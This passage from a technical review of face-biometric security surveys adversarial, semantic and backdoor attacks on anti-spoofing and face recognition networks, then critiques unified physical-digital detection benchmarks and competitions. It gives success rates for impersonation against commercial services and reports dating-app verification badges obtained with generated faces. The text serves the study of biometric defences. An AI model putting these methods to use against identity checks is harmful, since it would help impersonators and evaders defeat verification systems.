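A defence may work only because the test attacks ignore it, so Chen and colleagues also optimised perturbations against the detector and the corrector together, trying four combinations of losses. They report that accuracy averaged over ordinary and altered images stayed at 70% or more. If accuracy on ordinary images remained near 90%, an average of 70% would mean the system caught only about half of the altered fakes. This is still much better than no defence, but far below the 92% to 98% against attackers who ignored the corrector. The defence's designers ran these tests themselves, and another team might find a stronger combination of losses.

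Cao and colleagues tested how well ten existing defences withstood coloured light, including image clean-up, several kinds of adversarial training and two programs meant to detect altered images. The eight that kept the network as a live-or-fake classifier had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.62 on a mixture of ordinary and coloured images, even though the colours were random and not adapted to the defences. Perhaps these defences failed because most of them target small changes in pixels.

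Cao and colleagues trained a ninth classifier against the worst colour for each batch of images. It had an AUC of 0.79 on the mixture and 0.86 on ordinary images alone. When they ran AdvColor again on this improved classifier, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time. It needed more than 33,000 queries on average, so the defence slowed the attack but didn't prevent it.

### Whether good results on unseen attacks carry over

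A network can perform perfectly on new masks and cameras and still be easy to fool with a perturbation. For example, suppose the linear detector's 10,000 pixels form 5,000 neighbouring pairs. The two pixels in a pair always have the same brightness in unperturbed photographs, and they have the same weight, either 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose we then add 0.05 to one weight in each pair and subtract 0.05 from the other. The changes cancel out in every unperturbed photograph, so the detector's scores stay the same, as do its error rates on every held-out attack type and dataset. But the sum of the absolute weights rises from 100 to 500, so an attacker limited to 2/255 per pixel can move the score by 3.9 instead of 0.78.

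The experiments fit this argument. DBMNet was built for new domains, yet the white-box attacks fooled it almost every time. In the AdvGen tests, SSAN-R was the most resistant of the ten detectors but still accepted 75% of the attacks. SSAN-M, which uses the same method for handling new domains with a different network, accepted 80%, about the same as CDCN, which has no such method. The choice of network seems to have mattered at least as much as training for new domains.

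None of these studies measures both generalisation and adversarial robustness across a large and varied group of detectors, so a weak connection could still exist. It is most plausible for attacks such as AdvColor, because coloured light is a large change in recording conditions and a detector trained on more varied lighting might resist it better. Even then, the attack would search for the worst colour for the detector, while a held-out dataset contains whatever lighting its makers happened to use.

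### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also alter the training data so that the trained network accepts one particular fake, called the trigger, but otherwise behaves normally. This is called a backdoor attack. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) embedded the features of a trigger image in photographs of live faces. The poisoned photographs still looked like live faces and kept the label "live", so a person checking the data would probably not notice the change.

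Iwamatsu and colleagues tested two detectors, STDN and PatchNet, on two datasets of print and replay attacks. The table shows one result, in percent, for each combination of detector and test protocol. The first three rows use their own method of embedding features, and the last row uses an older method that leaves visible stripes.

| Detector and test | Share of data poisoned | ACER before | ACER after | Trigger accepted |
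|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW, trained on prints only | 50 | 12.7 | 19.1 | 100 |
| PatchNet, SiW, new poses and expressions | 60 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 100 |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU, new cameras | 80 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 43 |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU, new print and screen devices | 60 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 40 |

In two of the four cases, ordinary error did not rise, so a developer running a standard test would see no sign of the attack. The attacker also does not need to alter the image at the moment of use, only to present the trigger.

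The backdoor requires a lot of poisoned data, which limits the threat. Someone who can replace half or more of the training data has nearly as much control as the developer. A data supplier might have that access, but an outsider who slips in a few images would not. Iwamatsu and colleagues found that the backdoor succeeded most often in tests with unseen attack types. In the first row, for example, the trigger was a screen image and the training data contained no screens, so the network had no examples that contradicted the poisoned ones. Training on a wider range of attacks could make this kind of backdoor harder to plant, but it offers little protection against perturbations computed after training.

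## Pixel and semantic perturbations against face recognisers

An impersonator who gets past the anti-spoofing network must still match the victim, while someone hiding from a watchlist must avoid matching anyone on it. Either can try to do this by altering the image the recogniser receives.

### How a recogniser compares two faces

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe the usual steps. Software finds the face and aligns it, so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A network $F$ then turns it into an embedding, a vector that often has 512 numbers. Training moves embeddings of the same person together and those of different people apart. To compare an image $x$ with a stored reference $r$, the system computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and reports a match if

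$$\cos\big(F(x),F(r)\big) = \frac{F(x)\cdot F(r)}{\lVert F(x)\rVert\,\lVert F(r)\rVert} \ge \tau.$$

Some systems measure distance instead. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length 1 the two measures are equivalent, because $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$.

Developers choose the threshold $\tau$ by its false-positive rate, the share of pairs of different people that the recogniser wrongly matches. At a rate of $10^{-3}$, it wrongly matches one in 1,000 of these pairs. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but also rejects more genuine users.

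Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and an attacker's photograph has a cosine of 0.05 with the victim's reference. In an impersonation attack, the attacker alters the photograph until the cosine reaches 0.3. In a dodging attack, also called obfuscation, a person whose new photograph has a cosine of 0.7 with a police photograph tries to bring it below 0.3. With $t$ as the chosen victim's image and $x'$ as the altered one, the two aims are

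$$\text{impersonation: } \max_{x'} \cos\big(F(x'),F(t)\big), \qquad \text{dodging: } \min_{x'} \cos\big(F(x'),F(x)\big),$$

usually with a limit on how far $x'$ may differ from $x$. Dodging is generally easier, because the altered embedding only has to leave one small region, while an impersonator has to reach one.

### Noise and simple distortions

Early recognisers failed even on distortions that were not optimised to fool them. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, drew thin black lines across half of the images in two databases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of genuine pairs that the network VGG-Face accepted fell from 54.3% to 3.2% on one database and from 78.4% to 50.3% on the other. The share accepted by a commercial matcher without deep learning started lower and fell less,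 from 40.3% to 24.3% and from 24.1% to 20.9%. The commercial matcher accepted no genuine pairs when a black band covered the eyes.

Missed matches alone cannot explain the fall to 3.2%. About a quarter of the pairs contained two undistorted images, and at the old threshold these pairs alone would have kept the rate above 13%. The lines probably also made different people's images look alike to the network, which would have required a stricter threshold to keep false positives at 1%.

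Optimised noise needs much smaller changes. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) used projected gradient descent for dodging attacks on a modern recogniser, then tried the same images on a second one. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Limit on total change ($\ell_2$) | Photographs | Network used for the attack | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
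| 0.25 | LFW | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | FairFace | 89.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | LFW | 99.8 | 87.6 |
| 0.75 | FairFace | 99.8 | 5.3 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 112 pixels square, a total change of 0.75 amounts to about one brightness step out of 255 per value. So an attacker who knows the network succeeds almost every time with invisible noise. Success on a second network depends heavily on whose photographs the attacker alters. Kim and colleagues note that LFW and a common training dataset consist mostly of Caucasian faces, while FairFace does not. They suggest that the embeddings of two networks are organised similarly only around the kinds of face common in training.

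### Searching over attributes

A semantic attack changes a meaningful property of the face instead of adding noise. In the simplest version, the attacker adjusts a few settings of an image generator. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used generators that rebuild a face $x$ with chosen amounts of attributes such as glasses, age or skin tone. If $G(x,a)$ is the face with attribute settings $a$, $f_i$ is the classifier's score for the correct class and $f_t$ its score for another class, the search minimises

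$$\max\Big(0,\; f_i\big(G(x,a)\big) - \max_{t\neq i} f_t\big(G(x,a)\big)\Big).$$

The loss reaches zero when a wrong class scores as high as the correct one. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero before the attack begins.) At each step, the attacker computes how the loss depends on the attribute settings, through both the classifier and the generator, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. The attacker can change the pixels only through the generator, so the result should still look like a face.

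Joshi and colleagues found that attacks with more adjustable attributes were more effective. However, they attacked a classifier that labels faces male or female, so an attack only had to switch the label. Impersonation requires an embedding close to a specific other person's, and adjusting a few attributes may not be enough to produce one.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, tried a simple search on four recognisers, varying one attribute at a time between its original and edited values and looking for a match with a chosen person. At a false-positive rate of $10^{-3}$, the search succeeded for at most 0.31% of the images.

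### How SemanticAdv blends two versions of a face

SemanticAdv gives the attacker more freedom by working inside the generator. An encoder $E$ turns an image into a map of features, and a decoder $D$ turns such a map back into an image. The attacker encodes the face twice, once with its true attributes $c$ and once with one attribute changed, $c^{\text{new}}$, for example from black to blond hair. The adversarial image comes from a mixture of the two maps:

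$$f^* = \beta\odot E(x,c) + (1-\beta)\odot E(x,c^{\text{new}}), \qquad x^* = D(f^*).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that every value in the map has its own weight between 0 and 1. If a feature is 2.0 in the original and 5.0 in the edited version, a weight of 0.7 gives 2.9. The attacker searches for the weights that minimise

$$\max\big\{\kappa,\; d\big(F(x^*),F(t)\big)\big\} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}(\beta),$$

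where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $t$ is again the victim's image. The second term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring weights, which discourages speckled mixtures. Once the distance falls to $\kappa$, reducing it further brings no benefit, so $\kappa$ determines how close to the victim the attacker pushes the image.

Qiu and colleagues tested semantic edits to 17 attributes, mostly hair colours and expressions, on 1,280 people from CelebA. For every person and each of the four recognisers, at least one of the 17 edits worked at false-positive rates of both $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-4}$, the average success rate across attributes was between 77% and 96%. Edits to local shapes, such as a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows, worked less often than changes to skin or hair colour.

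Before blending, the edited images almost never matched the victim, so the attribute edit does not produce the impersonation by itself. It defines a region of plausible-looking images, and the adversarial search happens within that region.

When Qiu and colleagues knew the network, pixel noise and SemanticAdv both succeeded every time, so the main advantage of SemanticAdv is that it transfers better to unknown recognisers. To improve transfer, they optimised the images well beyond the match threshold of the known network. Images optimised only to one recogniser's $10^{-3}$ threshold matched on the three others 11% to 24% of the time. Images optimised to its stricter $10^{-4}$ threshold matched 84% to 89% of the time, with the test still at $10^{-3}$.

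They then sent images to two commercial services without any trial queries. The table shows the percentage of images that each service matched with the victim.

| Attack | Face++, $10^{-3}$ | Face++, $10^{-4}$ | AliYun, $10^{-3}$ | AliYun, $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise (Carlini–Wagner) | 37.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 9.5 |
| Attribute edit, then the same noise | 47.5 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
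| Pixel noise designed to transfer (M-DI²-FGSM) | 56.1 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| SemanticAdv | 67.7 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 19.5 |

The best result is 67.69% on Face++ at a false-positive rate of $10^{-3}$. On AliYun at the stricter setting, SemanticAdv leads the best pixel attack by only 1.5 percentage points. All the AliYun rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 images, so that lead would be three images. The services may have changed in the years since these tests.

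### Choosing the attribute

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (Khedr, Xiong and He, 2023) ranks facial attributes before attacking, whereas SemanticAdv doesn't predict which attribute will work best on a given face. One ranking method edits each attribute separately, compares the embeddings of the original and edited faces, and starts with the edit that gives the lowest cosine similarity. A second trains the recogniser to predict attributes and selects the edit that most changes a prediction. The attack then blends features from two layers of the generator and adjusts the mixture until the recogniser makes a mistake.

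Khedr and colleagues computed impersonation attacks on one of two recognisers and tested them on nine others at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the mean success rates across those nine, calculated from the results for each recogniser.

| Attack | Computed on FaceNet (%) | Computed on ArcFace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise (MI-FGSM) | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| Randomly chosen attributes | 23.1 | 37.3 |
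| SemanticAdv | 23.1 | 37.6 |
| Most significant attribute | 42.6 | 58.4 |

The headline figure of 80.5% is the highest single result averaged in these means. Images made with the same attack on ArcFace fooled another recogniser only 27.6% of the time. Dodging was easier, with success rates from 48.0% to 94.6% on the same nine networks.

Ranking the attributes seems to help, but the method also blends features differently from SemanticAdv, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of attribute. Changing the two most significant attributes together worked slightly less well than changing one. Qiu and colleagues found that SemanticAdv transferred better than pixel noise, but in Khedr and colleagues' tests MI-FGSM did better, by a wide margin when the attack used ArcFace. Semantic attacks are therefore not stronger than pixel attacks in general. Khedr and colleagues may have stopped each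 SemanticAdv image at the ordinary threshold instead of pushing it further, which could account for the reversal.

### Why a limit on pixel change does not cover an edit

Adversarial training prepares a network for every change within a size limit $\epsilon$, commonly 8 brightness steps per pixel value. A 112×112 colour image has 37,632 such values. If an edit adds dark glasses that change 5% of these values by 100 steps each, the largest change is more than 12 times the limit. The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is nearly three times what a change of 8 steps to every value would produce. The training loss therefore has no term for the image with glasses, so it does not directly constrain the network's output on that image.

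Raising the limit would not solve this. With a limit of 128 steps, an attacker could turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, from which no network could recognise the person. A size limit treats all changes of the same size alike, whether they add glasses or replace the face. To cover edits, developers would have to train on them.

Qiu and colleagues tested one adversarially trained recogniser, which was 46.7% accurate on images altered with pixel noise but only 10% accurate on SemanticAdv images. They also tested a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a face's attributes and the network's decision. At a setting that flagged 10% of ordinary images, it flagged 8% of SemanticAdv images and 12% of images with pixel noise, which is no better than flagging images at random.

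### Generating a new face that matches

Kim and colleagues start with a photograph of the person to match and generate a new face that differs in an attribute, such as gender, but that the recogniser accepts as the same person.

Kim and colleagues first collect embeddings of many faces that share the attribute, for instance 45,986 male faces from FairFace. Principal component analysis finds the $k=100$ directions along which these embeddings vary most. They found that faces built from combinations of these directions mostly keep the attribute. To make a male face that matches a woman, they keep only the part of her embedding $u$ that lies along these directions and rescale it to length 1. An inverse model, a network that turns embeddings into pictures, then generates the face.

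A small example in three dimensions shows the projection. Let $u=(0.48,\,0.36,\,0.80)$, and let the male faces lie along the first two axes. Dropping the third number and rescaling gives $(0.80,\,0.60,\,0)$, whose cosine with $u$ is 0.6. In general, for vectors spread evenly over $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb E\big[\cos^2(u,\text{projection})\big] = \frac{k}{d}.$$

With $k=100$ and $d=512$, the typical cosine is about 0.44. One recogniser in the experiments has a threshold of about 0.24 on LFW, so the new face should usually match.

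An attacker does not see the embeddings inside a commercial service but may receive a confidence score for each comparison. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the target photograph with 100 fixed faces, one for each direction, and convert the scores into a list of cosines $s$. They combine these with the embeddings $A$ of the same 100 faces in their own network and generate

$$\bar x = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{A^{T}R^{-1}s}{\lVert A^{T}R^{-1}s\rVert}\right),$$

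where $F^{-1}$ is the inverse model and $R$ contains the similarities among the 100 faces. The attack is "non-adaptive" because the attacker fixes all 100 comparisons in advance, so a service can't detect it by looking for gradually improving attempts. Measuring $R$ takes thousands of further comparisons, but the attacker makes them only once for each service.

On Amazon's CompareFaces service, up to 93.9% of the faces generated for FairFace photographs both matched the target and had the intended gender at the default confidence threshold of 0.8. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the highest rate was 13.7%. On the CelebA-HQ dataset, the rates were 92% to 99% at the default and 9% to 41% at 0.99. The scores matter greatly for unfamiliar faces, since almost none of the faces generated for FairFace matched without them.

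### Recognisers built to resist noise

Kim and colleagues tried the attack on four adversarially trained recognisers and one certified recogniser. A certified recogniser has a proven radius $r$ for each image, and no pixel change of total size up to $r$ can alter its decision. The table shows results on LFW in percent, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ranges cover five attributes. The pixel attack in the last column estimates gradients from repeated queries.

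| Recogniser | Genuine pairs accepted | New face, with scores | New face, without queries | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ArcFace loss | 38.9 | 0 | 0.5–4.0 | 2.3 |
| PGD training, CosFace loss | 28.5 | 0 | 0.2–1.2 | 1.6 |
| TRADES training, ArcFace loss | 12.8 | 0 | 0.9–12.2 | 1.7 |
| TRADES training, CosFace loss | 51.9 | 0 | 0.4–2.2 | 3.7 |
| Certified | 84.0 | 75.7–91.2 | 11.6–39.3 | 25.5 |

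All four adversarially trained recognisers resisted the score-based attack, but the certified one did not. The four are still impractical as a defence because they rejected 48% to 87% of genuine pairs. At the looser thresholds that gave them their best overall accuracy, they accepted 60% to 88% of genuine pairs but also matched 7% to 17% of pairs of different people. The attack without queries succeeded 4% to 83% of the time at these thresholds.

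The certificate covers only images within a small distance of a given photograph, and a newly generated face is far from any such photograph, so the certificate is still valid. Kim and colleagues suspect that the other four recognisers resisted the attack because their similarity scores follow a different pattern from those in the attacker's own network, which makes them a misleading guide for the attack. The four recognisers' thresholds, from 0.48 to 0.92, are much higher than the certified recogniser's 0.23. On all four, the version of the attack without queries did better than the version that uses scores, which supports this explanation.

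If it is correct, something other than resistance to pixel noise stopped the attack. A further experiment supports this. Kim and colleagues trained a recogniser without adversarial images but with a loss that packs each person's embeddings more tightly, which raised its threshold to between 0.3 and 0.4. It matched between 2.5% and 15.5% of generated faces, while two ordinary recognisers matched at least 96%. The attack had not been redesigned for this recogniser, so an attacker who used more directions might do better.

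### Whether the recogniser has made an error

A large enough edit can change who a face appears to be, so an attack that seems to fool the recogniser may have produced a correct result. A match is correct if people would also take the altered picture for the victim, and a rejection is correct if someone evading recognition no longer looks like themselves. Small pixel noise largely avoids this problem because the picture looks unchanged, but studies of semantic attacks need to show that the edited face still looks like the original person.

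The objection is most serious for dodging with significant attributes. Khedr and colleagues trained their generator on all 40 CelebA attributes, including gender and youth, and their ranking selects the edit that moves the embedding furthest. An edit that turns a young woman into an old man would rank highly, and most people would say the result shows someone else. Khedr and colleagues check image quality with mean squared error and structural similarity, which measure how much the picture changed but not whether it still shows the same person. The objection is weaker for impersonation, because changing someone's hair or age would rarely make them resemble a particular stranger.

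Qiu and colleagues limited themselves to 17 attributes that they regard as preserving identity. They showed 77 people an original and an altered image for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. The participants chose the SemanticAdv image in 39% of 2,620 trials and the image with pixel noise in 30%, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. This tests how natural the images look, but the participants did not say whether the two images showed the same person.

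Kim and colleagues checked attributes with an open classifier that was right 94% to 97% of the time on real photographs but may be less reliable on generated faces. If the recogniser matches a photograph of a man to a face that the classifier labels female, the recogniser has very probably made an error. The evidence is weaker for generated faces that differ from the target only in broad racial category, since some could still resemble the target. A direct test would be to ask people whether the target and the altered face are the same person.

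### Getting an altered face to the recogniser

None of these attacks had to pass an anti-spoofing network, so their success rates measure how often a recogniser errs after receiving an altered file. An attacker who can inject files and already has an ordinary photograph of the victim does not need these attacks. An altered face is more useful when a human also looks at the picture, or when the attacker wants one image to pass as two people.

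Kim and colleagues demonstrated such a case on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They generated faces from their own selfies, for example with a different apparent gender, and uploaded them as profile pictures. They then took the apps' live camera verification and received verification badges, though the attack worked only partly on Tinder. An anti-spoofing network had nothing to detect, because the camera recorded a real, live person and the false image was the reference photograph. A bank could have the same weakness if it lets customers upload their own reference photograph, but not if it captures the photograph under supervision.

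An attacker in front of a camera has to print, display or wear the alteration. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists wearable attacks that researchers have designed as eyeglass frames, hats and patches. A digital edit such as a SemanticAdv image is harder to transfer to a real face because a person cannot put on the blended features that produce the match. If the attacker shows the image on paper or a screen, the alteration has to survive re-capture and the image still has to pass the anti-spoofing network.

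A semantic attack could also target the anti-spoofing network itself. This network is a binary classifier, like the gender classifier that Joshi and colleagues fooled, so a search over glasses, hair or lighting might fool it more easily than it could make a recogniser mistake one person for another. The experiments on recognisers do not test this, and an edit that moves a face's embedding towards a stranger's will not necessarily make the anti-spoofing network classify a printed photo as live.

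## Tests that mix physical and digital attacks

Developers have usually built one network to detect prints, replays and masks, and another to detect deepfakes, which are faces that a neural network has swapped, animated or generated. More recently, researchers have trained single networks to detect all of these, along with adversarially altered faces. They call attacks made in front of the camera physical attacks, and altered or generated image files digital attacks. A digital face normally enters a system by injection, although an attacker can also show it to the camera on a screen.

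One reason to detect physical and digital attacks with a single network is that two networks need more computing power, and He, Liang and colleagues (2024) add in *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* that they are harder to maintain. Another is that attackers can choose either type of attack. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) argues that treating the two tasks separately is no longer sufficient because both kinds of fake keep improving.

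### Why a single "fake" class is difficult

Physical and digital attacks leave different traces in an image. Filming a print or screen distorts colours and adds moiré patterns. Among digital attacks, face swapping leaves distortions and mismatched edges, while adversarial attacks add computed noise. A network with a single "fake" label must assign all of these to the same class.

Suppose a detector measures fine detail in an image on a scale from 0 to 1, and a live face has a value of 0.5, a replay 0.9 because of its screen pattern, and a generated face 0.1 because it is too smooth. If the spoof score is a weight $w$ times this value, training on replays favours a positive $w$ and training on generated faces favours a negative one. No choice of $w$ and threshold catches both fakes and accepts the live face.

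A deep network can learn to flag both physical and digital attacks if its training data includes both. A network trained only on replays may score a generated face as more likely to be live than a real one.

### UniAttackData

*Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UniAttackData to test both situations. The dataset covers 1,800 African, East Asian and Central Asian people. Its physical attacks are prints and replays from an existing dataset, CASIA-SURF CeFA. Fang and colleagues applied 12 digital methods to the live videos. Six of these swap, edit or animate the face, and the other six add adversarial changes. The paper reports a total of 29,706 videos, but later papers give 28,706, which is consistent with the 5,400 physical attacks in the test protocols.

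Every person appears in both live and fake videos. Earlier collections merged separate datasets, so a network could tell live videos from fake ones by the person's identity or the background.

| Protocol | Attack images in training | Attack images in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1, known families | 1,800 physical, 3,600 digital | 2,700 physical, 14,306 digital |
| 2.1, unseen physical | 18,000 digital | 5,400 physical |
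| 2.2, unseen digital | 2,700 physical | 21,506 digital |

All three protocols use 3,000 live images for training and 4,500 for testing. Protocols 2.1 and 2.2 hold out a whole family of attacks, which is a much harder test than leaving out one kind of mask.

The next table compares ACERs (in percent) on known families with the mean of the two tests on unseen families. UniAttackDetection, Fang and colleagues' own method, adapts CLIP with fixed and learned text prompts. The CLIP and HiPTune results come from *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

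| Detector | Known families | Unseen family |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.35 | 34.60 |
| UniAttackDetection | 0.52 | 22.42 |
| CLIP | 1.02 | 15.27 |
| HiPTune | 0.33 | 10.38 |

Even an ordinary ResNet-50 makes few errors on known attack families, so the mixture of attacks is not the main difficulty in this dataset. The error on an unseen family is about 15 to 43 times as high. Part of this error comes from the threshold, which Fang and colleagues set on development data that excluded the unseen family. ResNet-50 had a mean EER of 19.5%, compared with an ACER of 34.6%.

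### Simulating the missing family

He and colleagues won the 2024 competition on UniAttackData with a ResNet-50 and simulated attacks. Their method turns live training images into artificial fakes. To imitate prints, it changes the image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. To imitate the moiré of a replay, it twists a copy of the image around its centre and blends it with the original. If a pixel has polar coordinates $(\rho,\theta)$, its new value is

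$$I'(\rho,\theta) = 0.8\,I(\rho,\theta) + 0.2\,I(\rho,\theta+k\rho),$$

where $k$ is a random number between 0.0005 and 0.01. With $k=0.001$, the value blended into a pixel 100 pixels from the centre comes from about 10 pixels away.

To imitate face swaps, the method makes two copies of a live image, changes the colours of one ($O_1$) and shifts or resizes the other ($O_2$). It then combines them with a distorted mask $M$ of the face:

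$$O = O_1\odot M + O_2\odot(1-M).$$

The result shows the same person but has the mismatched colours and edges of a crude swap.

| Test | Training | APCER (%) | BPCER (%) | ACER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Known families | With simulated attacks | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Unseen physical | Ordinary | 76.03 | 0.06 | 38.05 |
| Unseen physical | With simulated prints and replays | 2.55 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
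| Unseen digital | Ordinary | 88.59 | 0.11 | 44.35 |
| Unseen digital | With simulated swaps | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

The ordinary network accepted most attacks from the unseen family and almost never rejected a live face. A few simple simulations nearly eliminated these errors. On unseen physical attacks, simulated colour changes alone lowered the ACER to 3.62%, simulated moiré patterns alone to 6.18%, and both together to 1.32%.

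These results do not show that a detector can handle an unknown family of attacks. Although the test attacks were unseen during training, He and colleagues knew which family they belonged to. They trained a separate network for each protocol and chose the simulation to match that family.

The network also did surprisingly well on digital attacks. About half of the digital test images are adversarial, and the network must have caught at least 96% of them, although it had trained on simulated swaps and not on simulated adversarial noise. Adding random noise to the training images raised the ACER from 1.65% to 22.57%. Fang and colleagues altered only the face region in each digital attack and then restored the original background, which may have left similar edges in the adversarial images and the swaps. Those edges could explain how the network detected adversarial images without training on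 simulated ones. An attacker who alters the whole image would leave no such edge.

### The 2024 and 2025 competitions

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge*, report that 136 teams entered the competition and 13 reached the final. ACERs over the three protocols ranged from 2.34% to 52.10%. The top three teams had ACERs below 6%, while the fourth had 16.2%.

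The report's APCER and BPCER columns appear to be swapped. For their winning entry, He and colleagues give an APCER of 3.75% and a BPCER of about 0.93%, the reverse of the official table. Their version fits the data better because almost all the official "APCER" figures are multiples of 1/13,500, and the three tests contain 13,500 live images. With the columns corrected, the teams ranked seventh to twelfth made the same kind of error as the ordinary ResNet-50, accepting 54% to 67% of attacks but rejecting fewer than 8% of live faces.

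The 2025 competition used a larger dataset, UniAttackData+, which Liu and colleagues built from three existing datasets. It has 697,347 videos of 2,875 people and covers 54 attack methods, 14 physical and 40 digital. The new material includes transparent, plaster and resin masks, as well as faces from recent image generators. All 40,950 mask videos come from HiFiMask, a dataset of only 75 people, although Liu and colleagues describe every attack as covering every person.

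Liu and colleagues also introduced HiPTune, which keeps CLIP frozen and arranges learned prompts in a tree. The first level separates physical from digital attacks, the second separates groups such as flat fakes and masks, and the third separates finer types. At each level, the network selects the prompt that best matches the image. The tree resembles the Deep Tree Network, except that labels define its groups. HiPTune's ACER was 7.31% on new people, 14.26% on new methods within known types, and 25.68% on new types.

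The competition used the last of these tests, Protocol 3. Its training set contains flat physical attacks, edited faces and adversarial faces, while its test set contains masks and generated faces. Training therefore includes both physical and digital attacks, but not the types used in the test. *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 finalists out of 137 teams, with ACERs from 0.144% to 32.81%.

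| Team (rank) | ACER (%) | Preparation for new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Facevengers (1) | 0.144 | Reconstructed real images with a neural network to imitate traces of generation |
| TeleAI (2) | 0.178 | Made fakes with PuLID, ConsistentID and InstantID, and rendered resin masks |
| AKLab (3) | 0.53 | Grouped the unlabelled test images by similarity |
| bklzhn (4) | 2.10 | Trained on pairs of similar live and fake images |
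| FaceGuardians (6) | 8.11 | Rendered masks and made fakes with PhotoMaker and ConsistentID |

The low errors at the top need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues also used PuLID, ConsistentID, InstantID and PhotoMaker to generate some of the held-out attacks, so TeleAI and FaceGuardians had trained on output from some of the same programs. AKLab started from 13 known live faces and labelled the 100 test images closest to them as live. A bank cannot do this because it has to decide on each login as it arrives.

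AKLab's accuracy of 99.97% also implies that the test contained only about 100 live faces. Rejecting one more of them would raise the ACER by half a percentage point, which is more than the gap between first and third place.

The winning entry is better evidence of generalisation, because Ma and colleagues do not report that it used the test generators or grouped the test images. But its developers also knew that the test would include masks and generated faces. According to *A Generalizable Face Security Detection Method via Unified Texture and Semantic Feature*, the entry uses texture to detect synthetic faces and CLIP's features to detect masks, then combines the two results, so this "unified" detector still has two specialised parts.

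### Spoofing-aware prompt learning

In December 2025, Guo, Wang and colleagues proposed SPL-UAD in *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* to reduce the conflict between detecting physical attacks and detecting digital ones. They argue that words such as "real" and "fake" give CLIP little information, and that training on both attack types corrects a single set of prompts in contradictory ways. The method has five steps.

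1. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns descriptions of the classes into vectors.
2. A clustering algorithm, K-means, groups these vectors and computes the centre $q_i$ of each of $K$ groups.
3. Two learned matrices convert each centre into a context vector for the text encoder and one for the image encoder: $q_i^t=W^tq_i$ and $q_i^v=W^vq_i$.
4. At every layer $l$, the method inserts these vectors next to ordinary learned prompts $p$. The input to the image encoder becomes
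$$S_l^v=\big[e_l,\;x_{l,1},\dots,x_{l,M},\;q_1^v,\dots,q_K^v,\;p_{l,1}^v,\dots,p_{l,M^v}^v\big],$$
where $e_l$ summarises the whole image and the $x$ terms represent its patches. The text input has a similar form.
5. The network compares the image and text vectors to classify the face. During training, an augmentation step uses the prompts to find difficult examples.

Guo and colleagues say that separate branches handle physical and digital attacks, but their equations contain only one set of prompts for text and one for images. They also give no loss function that would show how training separates the two types of attack.

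The table shows their results on part of UniAttackData+, in percent.

| Method | ACER | EER | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.87 | 34.37 | 58.21 | 59.90 |
| CoOp | 71.29 | 71.29 | 21.97 | 27.18 |
| CFPL | 29.60 | 29.60 | 73.50 | 71.46 |
| SPL-UAD without context or augmentation | 34.90 | 39.80 | 66.10 | 61.20 |
| SPL-UAD with context only | 31.20 | 36.70 | 70.80 | 65.40 |
| SPL-UAD with augmentation only | 30.40 | 35.50 | 68.20 | 63.10 |
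| SPL-UAD, complete | 28.09 | 34.00 | 72.55 | 67.97 |

Both additions help, and they work best together. But SPL-UAD beats CFPL, an older method for physical attacks, by 1.5 percentage points on ACER and does worse on the other three measures. The ablation does not compare separate branches with a shared one, and the results are not broken down by attack family, so they cannot confirm that reducing the conflict caused the improvement.

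Several of the comparison figures are identical to those Liu and colleagues reported for Protocol 3, so the two papers probably used the same test. HiPTune's ACER on that protocol was 25.68%, lower than SPL-UAD's, but Guo and colleagues leave this result out of their table.

CoOp's AUC of 22% is far below chance, possibly because of the live videos chosen for training. Protocol 3 trains on 13,650 live videos, exactly the total number of videos in HiFiMask minus its mask videos. If these are the same videos, a network could learn to associate HiFiMask's cameras and lighting with live faces, and then accept masks recorded under the same conditions.

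### One detector or two

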